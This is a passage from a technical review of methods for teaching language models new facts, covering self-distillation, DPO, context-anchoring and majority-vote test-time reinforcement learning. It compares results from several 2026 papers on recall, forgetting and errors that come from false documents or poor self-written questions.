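The Wikipedia articles about natural disasters of 2025 in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* meet that condition, because Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered none of the questions correctly before training. The paper's method, self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), is on-policy. The student writes one answer per question, and the teacher scores it using a prompt that contains the article and a reference answer written by GPT-5. According to the paper's theory, the method should use reverse divergence, but Shenfeld and colleagues found that forward divergence worked best in practice.

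The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's recent weights. A teacher frozen at the start gave stable but weaker results, because its weights never included what the student had learned. Using the student's current weights as the teacher made training unstable, because small random changes in the probabilities fed back into the next targets and grew.

| Method | Every detail correct | No incorrect statement | Indirect questions |
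|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, from memory | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Continued pre-training | 9 | 37 | 7 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 80 | 95 | 80 |
| SDFT | 89 | 100 | 98 |
| Untrained, with the right article | 91 | 100 | 100 |

SDFT improves most over fine-tuning on the indirect questions, which name no disaster. It nearly matches the model that reads the right article, and this is the strongest result here for moving new facts into the weights.

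However, much of this result depends on including reference answers in the teacher's prompt. When the prompt contained only the article, the student got every detail right on 75% of questions, compared with 80% after fine-tuning on GPT-5's answers. Ji and colleagues' closed-book training has no reference answers, so 75% is the fairer guide to what distillation from a document alone can do. The corpus is also small, with nine events and about a hundred questions per article.

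SDFT relies on the model's ability to use its prompt. On a science task, SDFT scored lower than fine-tuning with a 3B model, but four points higher with a 7B model and seven points higher with a 14B model. It took about four times as long to run as fine-tuning. The student also learned to start answers with phrases such as "Based on the text...", as the teacher did, even though the student's prompt contained no text to refer to. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss mostly fixed this. Distillation can therefore transfer irrelevant style whenever the document changes how the teacher writes.

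### Mixing tokens from memory with tokens from the context

*MixSD* (2026) starts from the idea that a model forgets when it is trained on text to which it assigns very low probability. The method builds each training answer one token at a time from two versions of the original model, one with the correct answer in its prompt and one with only the question. Both continue the same partial answer, and the next token comes from the question-only version with probability λ and from the informed version otherwise. The student then trains on the finished text with the ordinary fine-tuning loss.

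The two versions largely agree on grammar and phrasing, which account for most of the tokens in a sentence. In ordinary fine-tuning on the reference answers, 27–42% of the tokens had a probability below about one in 3,000 under the original model. With λ at 0.3, the share was 4–8%.

The main test used facts about invented people, places and organizations. In the table, "recall" is the percentage of taught facts the model could give from memory, and "other" is its average score on five benchmarks of mathematics, programming and general knowledge. The on-policy row shows self-distillation much like SDFT, with eight answers per question.

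| Method | 1.7B recall | 1.7B other | 4B recall | 4B other | 8B recall | 8B other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0 | 56.5 | 0 | 82.6 | 0 | 72.2 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 99 | 14.3 | 100 | 43.2 | 100 | 46.1 |
| On-policy distillation | 99 | 5.1 | 100 | 60.6 | 99 | 61.8 |
| MixSD, λ = 0 | 96 | 8.6 | 99 | 76.4 | 100 | 66.7 |
| MixSD, λ = 0.3 | 100 | 39.9 | 94 | 74.3 | 99 | 70.0 |
| MixSD, λ = 0.5 | 97 | 40.3 | 89 | 77.5 | 97 | 72.4 |
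| MixSD, λ = 0.7 | 71 | 36.1 | 85 | 79.9 | 73 | 70.8 |

The trade-off is clear at λ = 0.7, where every model forgets some of the new facts' wording or never learns them. But for the 4B model, most of the benefit over fine-tuning comes without mixing (λ = 0). Letting the model phrase the answer itself raised its score on other abilities from 43.2 to 76.4, while mixing added at most 3.5 points and lowered recall by up to 14 points. Mixing matters far more for the 1.7B model, which lost more of its other abilities under on-policy distillation than under fine-tuning. Training on the model's own text therefore doesn't guarantee that it keeps its abilities.

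MixSD protected the 4B model's ability to work through problems much better than its earlier knowledge, a difference the average doesn't show. On GSM8K, fine-tuning cut the model's score from 92.6 to 23.4, while MixSD kept it above 91. On MMLU, which tests knowledge, the score fell from 77.6 to 68.1 with fine-tuning and to between 50.4 and 68.8 with MixSD.

MixSD also has a particular weakness with confident errors. At each position, its ideal target is a weighted average of the model's probabilities from memory and with helpful context, where λ is the weight on memory. In the earlier example, treated as a one-token answer, the correct answer has probability 0.20 from memory and 0.90 with context, while the error has 0.70 and 0.05. With λ at 0.5, the target gives the correct answer 0.55 and the error 0.38. With λ at 0.7, the error leads by 0.51 to 0.41. Tests on invented facts can't reveal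 this problem, because the model has no strong prior belief about them. In a further test, where real facts had to be replaced and λ was 0.3, MixSD learned the new facts about as well as fine-tuning did, and the 4B and 8B models kept over 90% of their other abilities.

### Recalling a fact and using it

High recall can also mean that a model has learned answers to particular questions. *From Memorization to Absorption* (Hou, An and colleagues, 2026) tests this with two sets of documents. BLANK has 776 documents with facts that Qwen3-4B hadn't learned. COUNTER has 252 articles in which an AI model replaced names, dates and other facts with consistent false ones, so that training has to override what a model has already learned. The questions ask for one fact, several facts together, or an inference, such as a person's age when they took a job, worked out from their birth year and the year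 they started.

The first three columns below show the percentage correct on BLANK. The last shows the share of COUNTER questions for which at least one of five answers contained the old belief.

| Method | One fact | Several facts | Inference | Old belief returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, from memory | 11.43 | 1.02 | 0.55 | 89.92 |
| Autonomous Learning | 43.40 | 2.05 | 6.56 | 37.57 |
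| Self-Tuning | 54.54 | 11.43 | 7.10 | 38.14 |
| GRIN | 52.49 | 21.16 | 31.69 | 24.05 |
| Untrained, with the document | 76.54 | 34.81 | 36.61 | 2.52 |

Self-Tuning, a strong method based on supervised fine-tuning, falls from 54.54% on single facts to 7.10% on inference. Part of that fall is because the inference questions are harder, since the same model's accuracy also halves when it has the document in its prompt. But Self-Tuning also falls relative to that with-document score, from about 71% of it on single facts to only 19% on inference.

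Self-Tuning also beats Autonomous Learning here, on both sets of documents and with a second model, Llama-3.2-3B. Ji and colleagues found the reverse on exams. Their exams covered subjects on which the models could already answer some questions, while these documents are new or contradict the model's existing answers, which may favour Self-Tuning's memorization exercises. The results may also differ because each team ran the other's method as a baseline, and baselines often get less tuning.

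GRIN, the new method, uses reinforcement learning. After ordinary fine-tuning on single facts, the model is given each document in its prompt and writes varied questions about it, with a "golden" answer to each. It then answers each question eight times from memory. A scoring rule gives each answer up to 2 points for having the right format, overlapping with the golden answer and including the golden answer's key word. Training makes an answer more likely if it scores above the average of the eight and less likely if it scores below.

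If all eight attempts fail, their scores are nearly equal, so the model learns little from them. GRIN therefore adds the golden answer to the group. Suppose every attempt scores only the 0.5 points for format and the golden answer scores 2. The average is then 0.67, so training makes the golden answer more likely with a weight of 1.33 and each failed attempt less likely with a weight of 0.17. Once all the attempts match the golden answer, every weight is zero. Hou and colleagues call this mixed-policy reinforcement learning because the group contains both the model's current answers and one written beforehand. Without the golden answers, average accuracy on BLANK fell to 1.83%, below the untrained model's 4.33%.

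On inference, GRIN scores 31.69%, close to the 36.61% of the untrained model with the document. Fine-tuning on the same questions reaches only 9.29%. The scoring rule may account for part of this, because its format prompts the model to recall relevant facts before answering, and writing facts down is known to help.

The golden answers are pseudo-labels, and many must be wrong, because the model that writes them answers only 36.61% of inference questions correctly with the document. Hou and colleagues argue that noisy questions do less harm in reinforcement learning than in fine-tuning, but they don't report how many golden answers were wrong. The replaced fact also persisted after GRIN training, appearing in nearly a quarter of the five-answer samples, compared with 2.52% when the model had the document.

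### Putting the context back

In *When Context Returns*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that a student that has learned a context often does worse when that context is put back in its prompt, even though restoring it should do no harm. They ran on-policy distillation in 14 combinations of model and task, using system prompts, hints for simple games and advice on solving mathematics problems as contexts. Restoring the context clearly lowered accuracy in eight of the 14 combinations.

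In one case, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answered 60.0% of medical questions correctly without its system prompt and 73.2% with it. Distillation raised accuracy without the prompt to 74.8% but lowered accuracy with it to 65.3%. Of the questions the trained model got right without the prompt, it got 15.7% wrong with it, a percentage Wang and colleagues call the harm rate. The loss trains only the answers given without the context, so the answers given with it can drift, as they can under DPO on closed-book pairs.

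Their remedy, No-Context Anchoring, adds a term that ties the answers with the context to those without it:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{distill}}+w\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{sg}[\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)]\,\big\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid c,x)\big)$$

The marker sg, for stop-gradient, means that training treats the answer without the context as fixed and changes only the answer with the context. The weight *w* was usually 0.5. The harm rate fell in 12 of the 14 settings, by 7.2 percentage points on average across all 14. In the medical example, the harm rate fell to 1.6%, and accuracy with the prompt rose to 75.3%.

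Some of the reported harm is probably due to chance. In the mathematics and game tests, the model sampled its answers at random, so a right answer could turn into a wrong one even if the context had no effect. For Qwen3-1.7B in mathematics, the harm rate was 15.9%, although accuracy was nearly the same with and without the context. In the medical and safety tests, the model always chose the most likely token, so random sampling didn't affect those harm rates. All the results come from a single random seed.

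The extra term trains the model to answer with the document the way it answers from memory, which is a serious concern for factual documents. If the model is still confidently wrong from memory, it learns to repeat the error even when given the correct document. The one large failure in the experiments fits this concern. On a navigation game, a student distilled from a larger model won 86.5% of games with the hints and 73.4% without them, so it still needed the hints. Anchoring lowered its win rate with the hints to 70.1%.

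An alternative is to train both kinds of answer towards the original teacher. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on medical questions, this made accuracy with the prompt drop to about 66% early in training before it recovered. Anchoring worked better. For documents, though, keeping the answers with the document close to the original model's seems safer, and is worth testing on facts that the student hasn't fully learned.

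Documents may also cause less trouble than instructions. In Kujanpää and colleagues' experiments, when both models used retrieval, the distilled Llama model scored 0.6 to 2.2 points higher than the untrained model on three of the Squadshifts sets and 0.8 points lower on the Reddit set. They did not count how often a restored document turned a right answer into a wrong one, but gains elsewhere roughly offset any such losses.

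### What the trained models keep

Ordinary fine-tuning on new material can badly damage a model's earlier abilities. In one case reported in *RoCo-ACE* (2026), it raised a vision-language model's accuracy on new facts from 16.4% to only 20.1%, while the average on six other benchmarks fell from 57.2 to 31.8. *Inject, Align, Recover* (Kou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports losses across several model families. Its three-stage method ends by merging the trained weights with the original ones. On average, this method scored 12.1 points higher than plain fine-tuning on general benchmarks and 3.6 points higher on questions about the documents.

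Distillation usually does less damage than fine-tuning. In Kujanpää and colleagues' experiments, distillation lowered MMLU-Pro scores by 4.3 points, compared with 6.4 for fine-tuning. Adding general instructions to each batch, and penalizing changes to the model's answers to them, reduced the drop to 1.1 points. This penalty reduces recall only slightly and would be easy to add to DPO.

SDFT has the best results for preserving earlier abilities, but they come from experiments that taught skills, not facts. After training on science questions, the average over six general benchmarks fell from 65.5 to 64.5 with SDFT and to 53.4 with fine-tuning. After training on tool use or medical reasoning, SDFT lost only 0.1 points. Much of fine-tuning's loss was in instruction following, where the score fell from 74.3 to 35.3 after the science training, while MMLU fell only from 71.7 to 64.6. Shenfeld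 and colleagues give no such scores for the models that learned about the 2025 disasters. The MixSD experiments tested the same models on both new facts and earlier abilities, and on-policy distillation lost between 10 and 51 points.

These experiments barely address whether new facts last, because they test recall at the end of the training that taught the facts. A model trained with SDFT kept three skills that it learned one after another, whereas a fine-tuned model lost each skill as training on the next began, but nobody repeated this test with facts. Hou and colleagues also taught their documents in a single round.

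None of these papers compares distillation directly with contrastive pairs. The closest is Hou and colleagues' test of Autonomous Learning, which includes no distillation method and doesn't measure whether the model keeps its earlier abilities. A fair comparison would use the same documents, questions and context-supplied answers for both methods, test recall of the facts, then test it again after further training on something else. DPO might produce better recall at first because it pushes the model past the teacher's answer distribution, while distillation might preserve more of the model's earlier abilities because it stops at that distribution.

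## When the answer given with the document is wrong

Distillation and DPO both train a model towards the answers it gives with the document, whether or not those answers are true. An answer can be wrong because the document is false or out of date, or because the model generated a poor question about it, misread the passage, or ignored the passage and answered from memory.

### A false or outdated document

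If the document is false, a model that reads it well learns more errors than one that reads it badly. Suppose a model answering from memory gives the correct answer with probability 0.70 and a particular false answer with probability 0.10, and an outdated document changes these probabilities to 0.05 and 0.90. Distillation then trains the model toward a closed-book probability of 0.90 for the false answer. The ideal DPO solution with β = 0.5 gives the false answer a probability of 0.998. DPO also directly lowers the probability of the correct answer, because the model usually gives that answer from memory and DPO labels answers from memory as rejected.

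Models do learn false facts this way. For example, training on Hou and colleagues' altered articles made the model much less likely to give the old, true answers.

A model that tends to disregard its documents is partly protected from errors in them. In *Context-DPO*, Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024) changed facts in passages about well-known subjects, for instance making the English footballer Bobby Moore an American. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, gave the passage's answer to 12.1% of the single-fact questions and the real-world answer to 56.7%. Llama-2-7B, a much weaker model, gave the passage's answer to 61.5%. But the same tendency would make GPT-4o a poor teacher when a true document reports a recent change, and neither loss distinguishes such a document from a false one.

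### Poor questions

Most of these methods also have a model write the training questions, and those questions determine what the student can learn. In *Self-Study Reconsidered*, Alimaskina, Shveykin and colleagues (2026) studied this step alone. They had Qwen3 models write thousands of questions and other requests about a research paper, a set of long clinical documents and a collection of scientific articles. Another model then marked the text that supported each question or request.

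Some of the questions were unusable. Of the questions that the four-billion-parameter model wrote about the research paper, 13.3% had no reliable support in the passage, and another 13.8% were templates that the model had failed to fill in. A model eight times larger filled in every template, but 11.8% of its questions still lacked reliable support.

The usable questions were unevenly spread. On the clinical documents, they covered between 76% and 86% of the text. Most of that coverage came from the early questions, and later ones repeatedly covered the same passages. Asking for different kinds of question helped only a little, because the prompts often produced questions about the same passages. Headings, tables, dense numbers and leftover formatting attracted questions regardless of content. When the researchers put a banner reading "MOST IMPORTANT PASSAGE IN THIS EXCERPT" above a dull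 paragraph, the share of questions about it rose from 25.2% to 36.3%.

They also scattered copies of a meaningless piece of web-page code through the documents, of the kind that careless text extraction leaves behind. Averaged over six models, 53% to 85% of the questions were then about the code, depending on the document collection. Requiring each question to be about a given sentence cut this to between 17% and 53%, though such questions can miss facts that span several sentences. Text in a document can also distort the answers, because models often follow it when it looks like an instruction.

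*AFCS* (2026) similarly observes that text generated from a passage often leaves out secondary names and list items. To address this, it extracts individual facts, checks them against the source, and generates training text about each one.

If no question covers a fact, neither loss trains the model on it, so a confident error about it can remain however long the model trains on the document. Many questions about the same fact can cause overtraining, which is more likely under DPO with a small β than under distillation. Distillation's gradient shrinks as the student comes to match the teacher, but DPO with a small β keeps widening the gap between the two answers at almost full strength.

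If the passage doesn't answer the question, the model has to guess. When the teacher spreads its probability over several guesses, distillation passes that uncertainty on to the student, whereas a single preference pair marks one sampled guess as the better answer. A simple filter can remove some bad questions. *GATES* (2026), for example, drops questions and target answers that mention "the passage" or "the document", because the student will have no document.

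### A misread passage and an ignored one

Even when the document is true and the question is good, the model may misread the passage. Distillation then copies the error, and DPO can make it even more likely. How often the model misreads depends heavily on the question. Hou and colleagues' model, with the document in its prompt, answered most single-fact questions correctly but got most inference questions wrong. Harder training questions therefore produce more wrong targets.

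Models also ignore passages, or follow them only in part. In *Accept or Repair*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open models passages from Natural Questions, some edited to replace the answer with another of the same type, such as a different actor's name. The average F1 score was 76.0 with the original passages and 56.9 with the edited ones. Part of the gap may come from edits that made the passage less coherent, but the models also often gave the answer they had learned in training.

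When a model ignores the document completely, neither DPO nor distillation changes the error on average, but ordinary fine-tuning on sampled answers can strengthen it. For example, if the error has a probability of 0.70 and the correct answer 0.20, sampling one-token training answers at a temperature of 0.25 makes the error 99% of the training data.

When a model follows the passage only in part, distillation copies the mixture, including the part that comes from memory. DPO amplifies whatever change the passage made. This can correct an error, but it can also damage an answer that was already right, and there is some evidence of both from a method that involves no training. Context-aware decoding gives each next token a probability proportional to

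$$P\left(\frac{P}{R}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where P and R are the token's probabilities with and without the passage. The ideal DPO solution has the same form for whole answers, with α equal to 1/β − 1. The decoding method is therefore a rough preview of what DPO would do if training went perfectly.

In Lee and colleagues' tests, context-aware decoding raised the score on edited passages from 56.9 to 62.4 but lowered it on the original ones from 76.0 to 72.5. Across three sets of ordinary passages, it replaced 12.2% of the correct answers with wrong ones. Some of that is chance, because sampling a second answer also turns some right answers wrong, but context-aware decoding did so more often. The losses were largest where the model already gave the answer a high probability from memory. This follows from the formula, because an answer that was less likely from memory can easily gain by a larger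 factor. A β of 0.1 corresponds to an α of 9, far above the values people use in decoding.

Lee and colleagues avoid most of the damage by keeping any answer that appears in the passage and using the contrast to replace only answers that don't. This rule raised the scores to 65.2 on edited passages and 78.2 on original ones. A similar rule could select which context-supplied answers to train on, though a wrong answer can also appear in the passage.

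### Training the model to read

The pair of answers used in closed-book training can also teach a model to pay more attention to its documents. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SSFO*, label the context-supplied answer chosen and the closed-book answer rejected, as Ji and colleagues do, but they keep the document *c* in the prompt during training. The loss is ordinary DPO with

$$\Delta(y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x,c)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x,c)}$$

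The model never has to produce the answer without the document. It learns to prefer the answer it would give after reading the document to the one it would give from memory, so the training changes how it reads but doesn't directly affect what it can recall.

Tang and colleagues used about 800 pairs built from real search queries and discarded replies such as "I don't know". The scores below are the percentage of outputs that contain the reference answer. The passages in NQ-Swap are edited, like those in Lee and colleagues' tests, and the other two sets use ordinary passages.

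| Model | NQ-Swap before | NQ-Swap after | NQ-Open before | NQ-Open after | SQuAD before | SQuAD after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 73.5 | 81.2 | 80.2 | 84.4 | 88.2 | 89.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 67.8 | 86.7 | 79.1 | 87.5 | 84.8 | 89.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 65.8 | 79.7 | 79.2 | 83.9 | 88.8 | 92.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4 | 84.2 | 82.3 | 83.9 | 90.3 | 92.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 81.8 | 87.5 | 83.5 | 84.5 | 91.2 | 92.7 |

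These are good results for so little data, and the Llama model's score on a test of instruction following rose slightly, from 2.54 to 2.70. But this way of scoring rewards copying, because a copied sentence will often contain the reference answer without really answering the question. In one of the paper's examples, the question is what people often call cultural imperialism, and the trained model recites most of the passage's first sentence.

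*Context-DPO* has the same aim but uses passages with deliberately false facts. It builds its pairs from known facts, with the answer that follows the passage as chosen and the real-world answer as rejected. It raised the rate at which Llama-3-8B followed altered single-fact passages from 35.8% to 69.7%. In Tang and colleagues' comparison on NQ-Swap, it scored 82.8% with Llama and 79.6% with Mistral. SSFO, with its unchecked pairs, did about as well on one model and better on the other.

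Both answers in SSFO's pairs became less likely during training, as often happens with DPO. Tang and colleagues found that the lost probability went mainly to words supported by the prompt, which they consider beneficial. A variant that pushes the rejected answer's probability down harder raised Llama's NQ-Swap score to 82.8% but lowered Mistral's to 85.5%. Closed-book training may not bring the same benefit, because the prompt contains no passage to supply those words.

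A model trained with SSFO would probably be a better teacher when a true document contradicts what the model remembers, and these are also the documents most worth learning from. Tang and colleagues tested it only as a reader, however. The improvement might be small for ordinary passages, since Llama's error rate on SQuAD fell only from 11.8% to 11.0%. When the document is false, the SSFO model would be a worse teacher because it would follow the document more faithfully. SSFO also gives no useful signal on passages that the model ignores completely, because its answers with and without the passage then differ only by chance. Anyone who tries this should probably have the student learn from a frozen copy of the SSFO model, so that closed-book training can't undo the improvement in reading, and should also monitor how much the model copies from the document.

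### Wrong worked solutions in mathematics

In mathematics, a wrong solution in the teacher's prompt often does not harm the student. Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues tested this in *On-Policy Self-Distillation Does Not Require Verified Privileged Information* (2026) with two four-billion-weight students, one for text problems and one for problems with images. A larger model wrote three solutions to each training problem. The researchers kept only the problems for which it wrote at least one correct and one incorrect solution, so that they could compare the effects of correct and incorrect solutions on the same problems.

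The self-distillation was on-policy, so the student wrote its own solutions, and the teacher, which had an expert solution in its prompt, scored them. For comparison, other students learned to reproduce the expert solutions through ordinary fine-tuning. Before training, average accuracy was 61.10% on the text tests and 62.38% on the vision-language tests. The table gives the change in percentage points.

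| Method | Solutions used | Text | Vision-language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-distillation | Expert's, correct | +1.95 | +3.69 |
| Self-distillation | Expert's, incorrect | +1.95 | +2.98 |
| Fine-tuning | Expert's, correct | −5.65 | +2.06 |
| Fine-tuning | Expert's, incorrect | +0.56 | +0.93 |
| Self-distillation | Student's own, correct | +0.83 | +1.02 |
| Fine-tuning | Student's own, correct | +0.93 | +1.19 |
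| Fine-tuning | Student's own, incorrect | +0.47 | +1.25 |

Self-distillation gained about as much from incorrect expert solutions as from correct ones. The gains on text were exactly equal, but this is a coincidence, since the gains on the three tests differed by up to 2.5 points and each test has only 30 problems. On the vision-language problems, fine-tuning gained less than half as much from incorrect solutions as from correct ones. Fine-tuning's text results are hard to interpret because even correct solutions made the student much worse, so something other than correctness must have caused the drop.

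The vision-language gains were largest on 3,044 problems that the expert had solved and the untrained student had not. Self-distillation raised accuracy on them by 11.8 points with correct solutions and 11.1 with incorrect ones, while fine-tuning raised it by 5.3 and 2.1 points. In self-distillation, the student's own solutions helped much less than the expert's, so the benefit seems to come from the expert's better reasoning, which is present even in solutions that reach a wrong answer. This is a reason for caution when training on documents, where the model usually writes its own targets.

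To find out why errors mattered so little, Radevski and colleagues had the untrained student answer each of 500 problems once, then compared the changes that different teacher prompts would make to the token probabilities of each answer. They measured agreement by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two changes point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. Each row below compares a prompt with one that contains a correct solution.

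| Solution in the teacher's prompt | Text | Vision-language |
|---|---|---|
| Another correct solution | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| An incorrect solution | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| The same solution with a wrong final answer | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| A solution to a different problem | 0.63 | 0.34 |

An incorrect solution pushes the student in nearly the same direction as a second correct one. The differences are mostly near the end, in the final answer, which makes up only 0.7% of the tokens on text problems and 2.3% on vision-language problems. In the text setting, 69% of the student's answers also hit a limit of 1,024 tokens before stating a result, so there was often no final-answer token for the wrong answer to affect. Fine-tuning lacks this protection because it trains the student to reproduce the entire solution, including the mistake.

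The incorrect solutions were also probably near misses, since the expert had solved every problem at least once. Radevski and colleagues did not test problems beyond the expert's ability, where its reasoning might be wrong from the start.

Another experiment suggests that the content of the solution matters even less. Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?*, gave the teacher a solution to a different problem. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, Qwen3-4B's score rose from 23.2% to 30.8% with the matching solutions and to 31.5% with the unrelated ones. Using one fixed example throughout training raised it to 35.8%, or 36.0% when the example contained an inserted error. But physics examples and the bare final answer each lowered the score to 18.7%, and a worked example of 1 + 1 lowered it to 5.2%. The student seems to learn a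 way of working through problems, which an example can demonstrate even if its last line is wrong.

### Why short factual answers are different

Short factual answers probably lack this protection. Radevski and colleagues tested only mathematics, so this is an inference from their explanation. In a thousand-token solution, 0.7% is only seven tokens, but in a reply such as "The game took place in February 2016", the date is a large part of the text. It accounts for an even larger part of the training signal, because the document hardly changes the probabilities of the other words. A false document would then push the student in the opposite direction from a true one on the date, even though both would push it in the same direction on the other words.

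The student can't work out the right date from a wrong one by reasoning more carefully, whereas a wrong solution in mathematics can still contain a useful method that the student may be able to apply correctly.

The content of the teacher's prompt also matters more when the student has to learn something it wouldn't otherwise do. One task in *Disentangling Self-Distillation* (2026) requires arithmetic in base 9. When the teacher saw only the final result and not a full worked response, both teacher and student wrote their calculations in base 9 less than 4% of the time. New facts are an extreme case. The student can't have learned about the floods and earthquakes of 2025 from an article's general style, so it must have learned about them from the content. If that content had been false, the student would have learned it too.

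So documents still need checking, despite the finding that self-distillation doesn't need verified solutions. Longer answers might make an error a smaller part of the loss, but the model would still learn the error wherever the answer states it.

### When the teacher's context harms long reasoning

A correct solution in the teacher's prompt can also make a student worse. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) trained five models on mathematics with full, correct solutions in the teacher's prompt. These models write long reasoning before they answer, often checking and revising their work. Average accuracy on three competitions fell for all five. The largest drop was for Qwen3-1.7B, from 37.2% to 30.8%, and the smallest was for OLMo-7B-Think, from 61.2% to 60.4%.

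When limited to 4,000 to 8,000 tokens of reasoning, the trained models did about as well as before or better, but they did worse with limits of around 32,000 tokens and above. On-policy training itself did not cause the harm. When a larger teacher without the solution trained Qwen3-1.7B, accuracy rose to 39.2%, but when the same teacher was given the solution, accuracy fell to 35.0%.

Because the teacher already has the solution, it gives low probability to words such as "wait" and "maybe", even at points where the student is about to catch a mistake. After training with the larger teacher and the solution, the student wrote "wait" 2.54 times per thousand tokens, down from 3.85. Kaur and colleagues say this drop is consistent with the loss of accuracy but doesn't prove what caused it.

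A correct solution can do harm in one experiment while an incorrect one helps in another, probably largely because the students train on different kinds of text. Kaur and colleagues trained on long reasoning. In Radevski and colleagues' text experiment, the student wrote short solutions with its reasoning mode off during training, and used that mode only in the test. When Kaur and colleagues also turned reasoning off during training, Qwen3-4B's accuracy hardly changed, going from 59.1% to 59.0%, which is close to the small gain that Radevski and colleagues found.

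The loss differed too. In the text experiment, Radevski and colleagues clipped it, capping how much any one token could contribute. *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that clipping can reverse the direction of training. Suppose the teacher gives "therefore" a probability of 0.9 and "wait" 0.1, while the student gives them 0.6 and 0.4. Ordinary distillation would make "wait" less likely. With a very low cap, the term for "therefore" becomes a constant and has no gradient, so only the term for "wait" affects training. Training then raises the student's probability for "wait", moving it further from the teacher's. The first step is the same as if the target for "wait" were 0.46 instead of 0.1.

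He and colleagues found this in practice. Without clipping, Qwen3-1.7B's answers shortened from about 3,900 tokens to 2,500, and its accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 14.8% to 9.4%. With clipping, Qwen3-8B's answers more than doubled in length, and its accuracy rose from 26.3% to 49.6%. They then deliberately trained students to move away from the teacher, and Qwen3-8B's accuracy reached 73.8%. Solutions to unrelated problems worked nearly as well.

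The reasoning mode was off, so these gains look less like new knowledge. With it on, Qwen3-8B scored 75.8% on the same competition before this training, in Kaur and colleagues' tests. Moving the model away from the teacher had mostly restored long reasoning that it could already do.

Clipping doesn't reliably help, either. In one pair of runs in *When Clipping Reverses Correction* (2026), accuracy with clipping rose from 72.7% to 75.6% after 50 steps, then fell to 53.3% after 200. By then, a quarter of the answers ended in a loop. Without clipping, final accuracy was 66.1%.

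This explains much of the conflict on text problems, but not the vision-language gains, which Radevski and colleagues achieved without clipping. In the vision-language experiments, solutions to other problems also gave a much weaker and different signal, so the content of the solution seems to have mattered more there. The answers were also fairly short, which may have helped. The tests limited them to 8,192 tokens, about the length at which Kaur and colleagues' students also did well. Kaur and colleagues did not try incorrect solutions. If correct and incorrect solutions push a student in nearly the same direction, both should harm long reasoning to a similar degree.

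Researchers also disagree about which contexts are safest. Kaur and colleagues found that showing the teacher only the final answer did less harm than showing it a full solution, while *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of the field, ranks the final answer as the riskiest thing to show. The review counts information as safe if the student could work it out from what it will see in use, and as harmful if the student would have to memorize it. That may be sensible for mathematics, but it would rule out teaching new facts, since memorizing them is the purpose.

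Kaur and colleagues tested only mathematics and number puzzles, so training on documents may not shorten a model's reasoning about facts in the same way. Whether it does is worth measuring, because models recall facts better when they first write down related ones. A student that learned to answer as directly as a teacher with the document in its context could lose some of that benefit, even on facts it already knew.

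## What happens when agreement is the only reward

In the methods so far, at least one of the answers drew on something outside the model's weights, usually a document. Training can also use no outside source. The model answers the same question many times, and each answer earns a reward for agreeing with the others. This reward does not depend on whether the answers are true, so the result depends mostly on whether the model already favours the right answer.

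*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang et al., 2025) introduced the best-known version, test-time reinforcement learning. It uses the majority vote from self-consistency as a training target instead of just a way to choose an answer. The most common answer among the samples becomes a pseudo-label, and each sample gets a majority-vote reward of 1 if it matches the label and 0 if it doesn't. The method is called "test-time" because it trains on the test questions, without their answers.

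### One update on a wrong majority

Suppose a model is asked ten times when the 50th Super Bowl took place and must answer from memory. It answers 2011 six times, 2016 (the correct year) three times, and 2022 once. The majority vote makes 2011 the label, so the six 2011 answers each receive a reward of 1, and the other four, including the three correct ones, receive 0.

Zuo and colleagues mostly train with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that subtracts the group's average reward from each sample's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Here the average is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.49, so each 2011 sample gets a weight of +0.82 and each of the others gets −1.22. The update makes 2011 more likely and the other two years less likely. The three samples with the correct year get the same penalty as the one that says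 2022, because the vote keeps only the most common answer. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticizes majority voting for discarding the rest of the answer distribution.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out where such updates lead (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards). Let *p* be the probability of the majority answer, and let β again be the weight on the penalty for drifting from the starting model. If the label stayed fixed and training ran to the optimum, the new probability would be

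$$p^{*}=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+(1-p)}$$

With β at 1, the probability of 2011 rises from 0.60 to 0.80 and that of 2016 falls from 0.30 to 0.15. A real update makes only part of this change, but the next vote starts from the new probabilities. After five rounds of full updates, the model would answer 2011 more than 99% of the time and 2016 about once in 300 samples.

He, Zuo and colleagues prove that the probability of the first majority answer converges to 1 if that answer keeps winning the vote and every update makes progress. The first condition can fail by chance. With the probabilities above, 2016 would win about 11% of ten-sample votes, and the update would then favor the correct answer. But each win for 2011 makes a win for 2016 less likely in the next round.

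An answer can become dominant even if it starts with far less than 60% of the samples. In one test, He, Zuo and colleagues trained separately on each of four mathematics problems, with 1,024 samples per vote. The leading answers started with between 6.6% and 15.1% of the probability, kept their lead throughout, and had between 98.5% and 99.8% after 50 updates.

### The early gains

Majority-vote training can still improve a model a lot. The table shows accuracy in percent before and after training, with a separate training run for each test. AMC is a school mathematics competition that is easier than AIME, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions with four options each.

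| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
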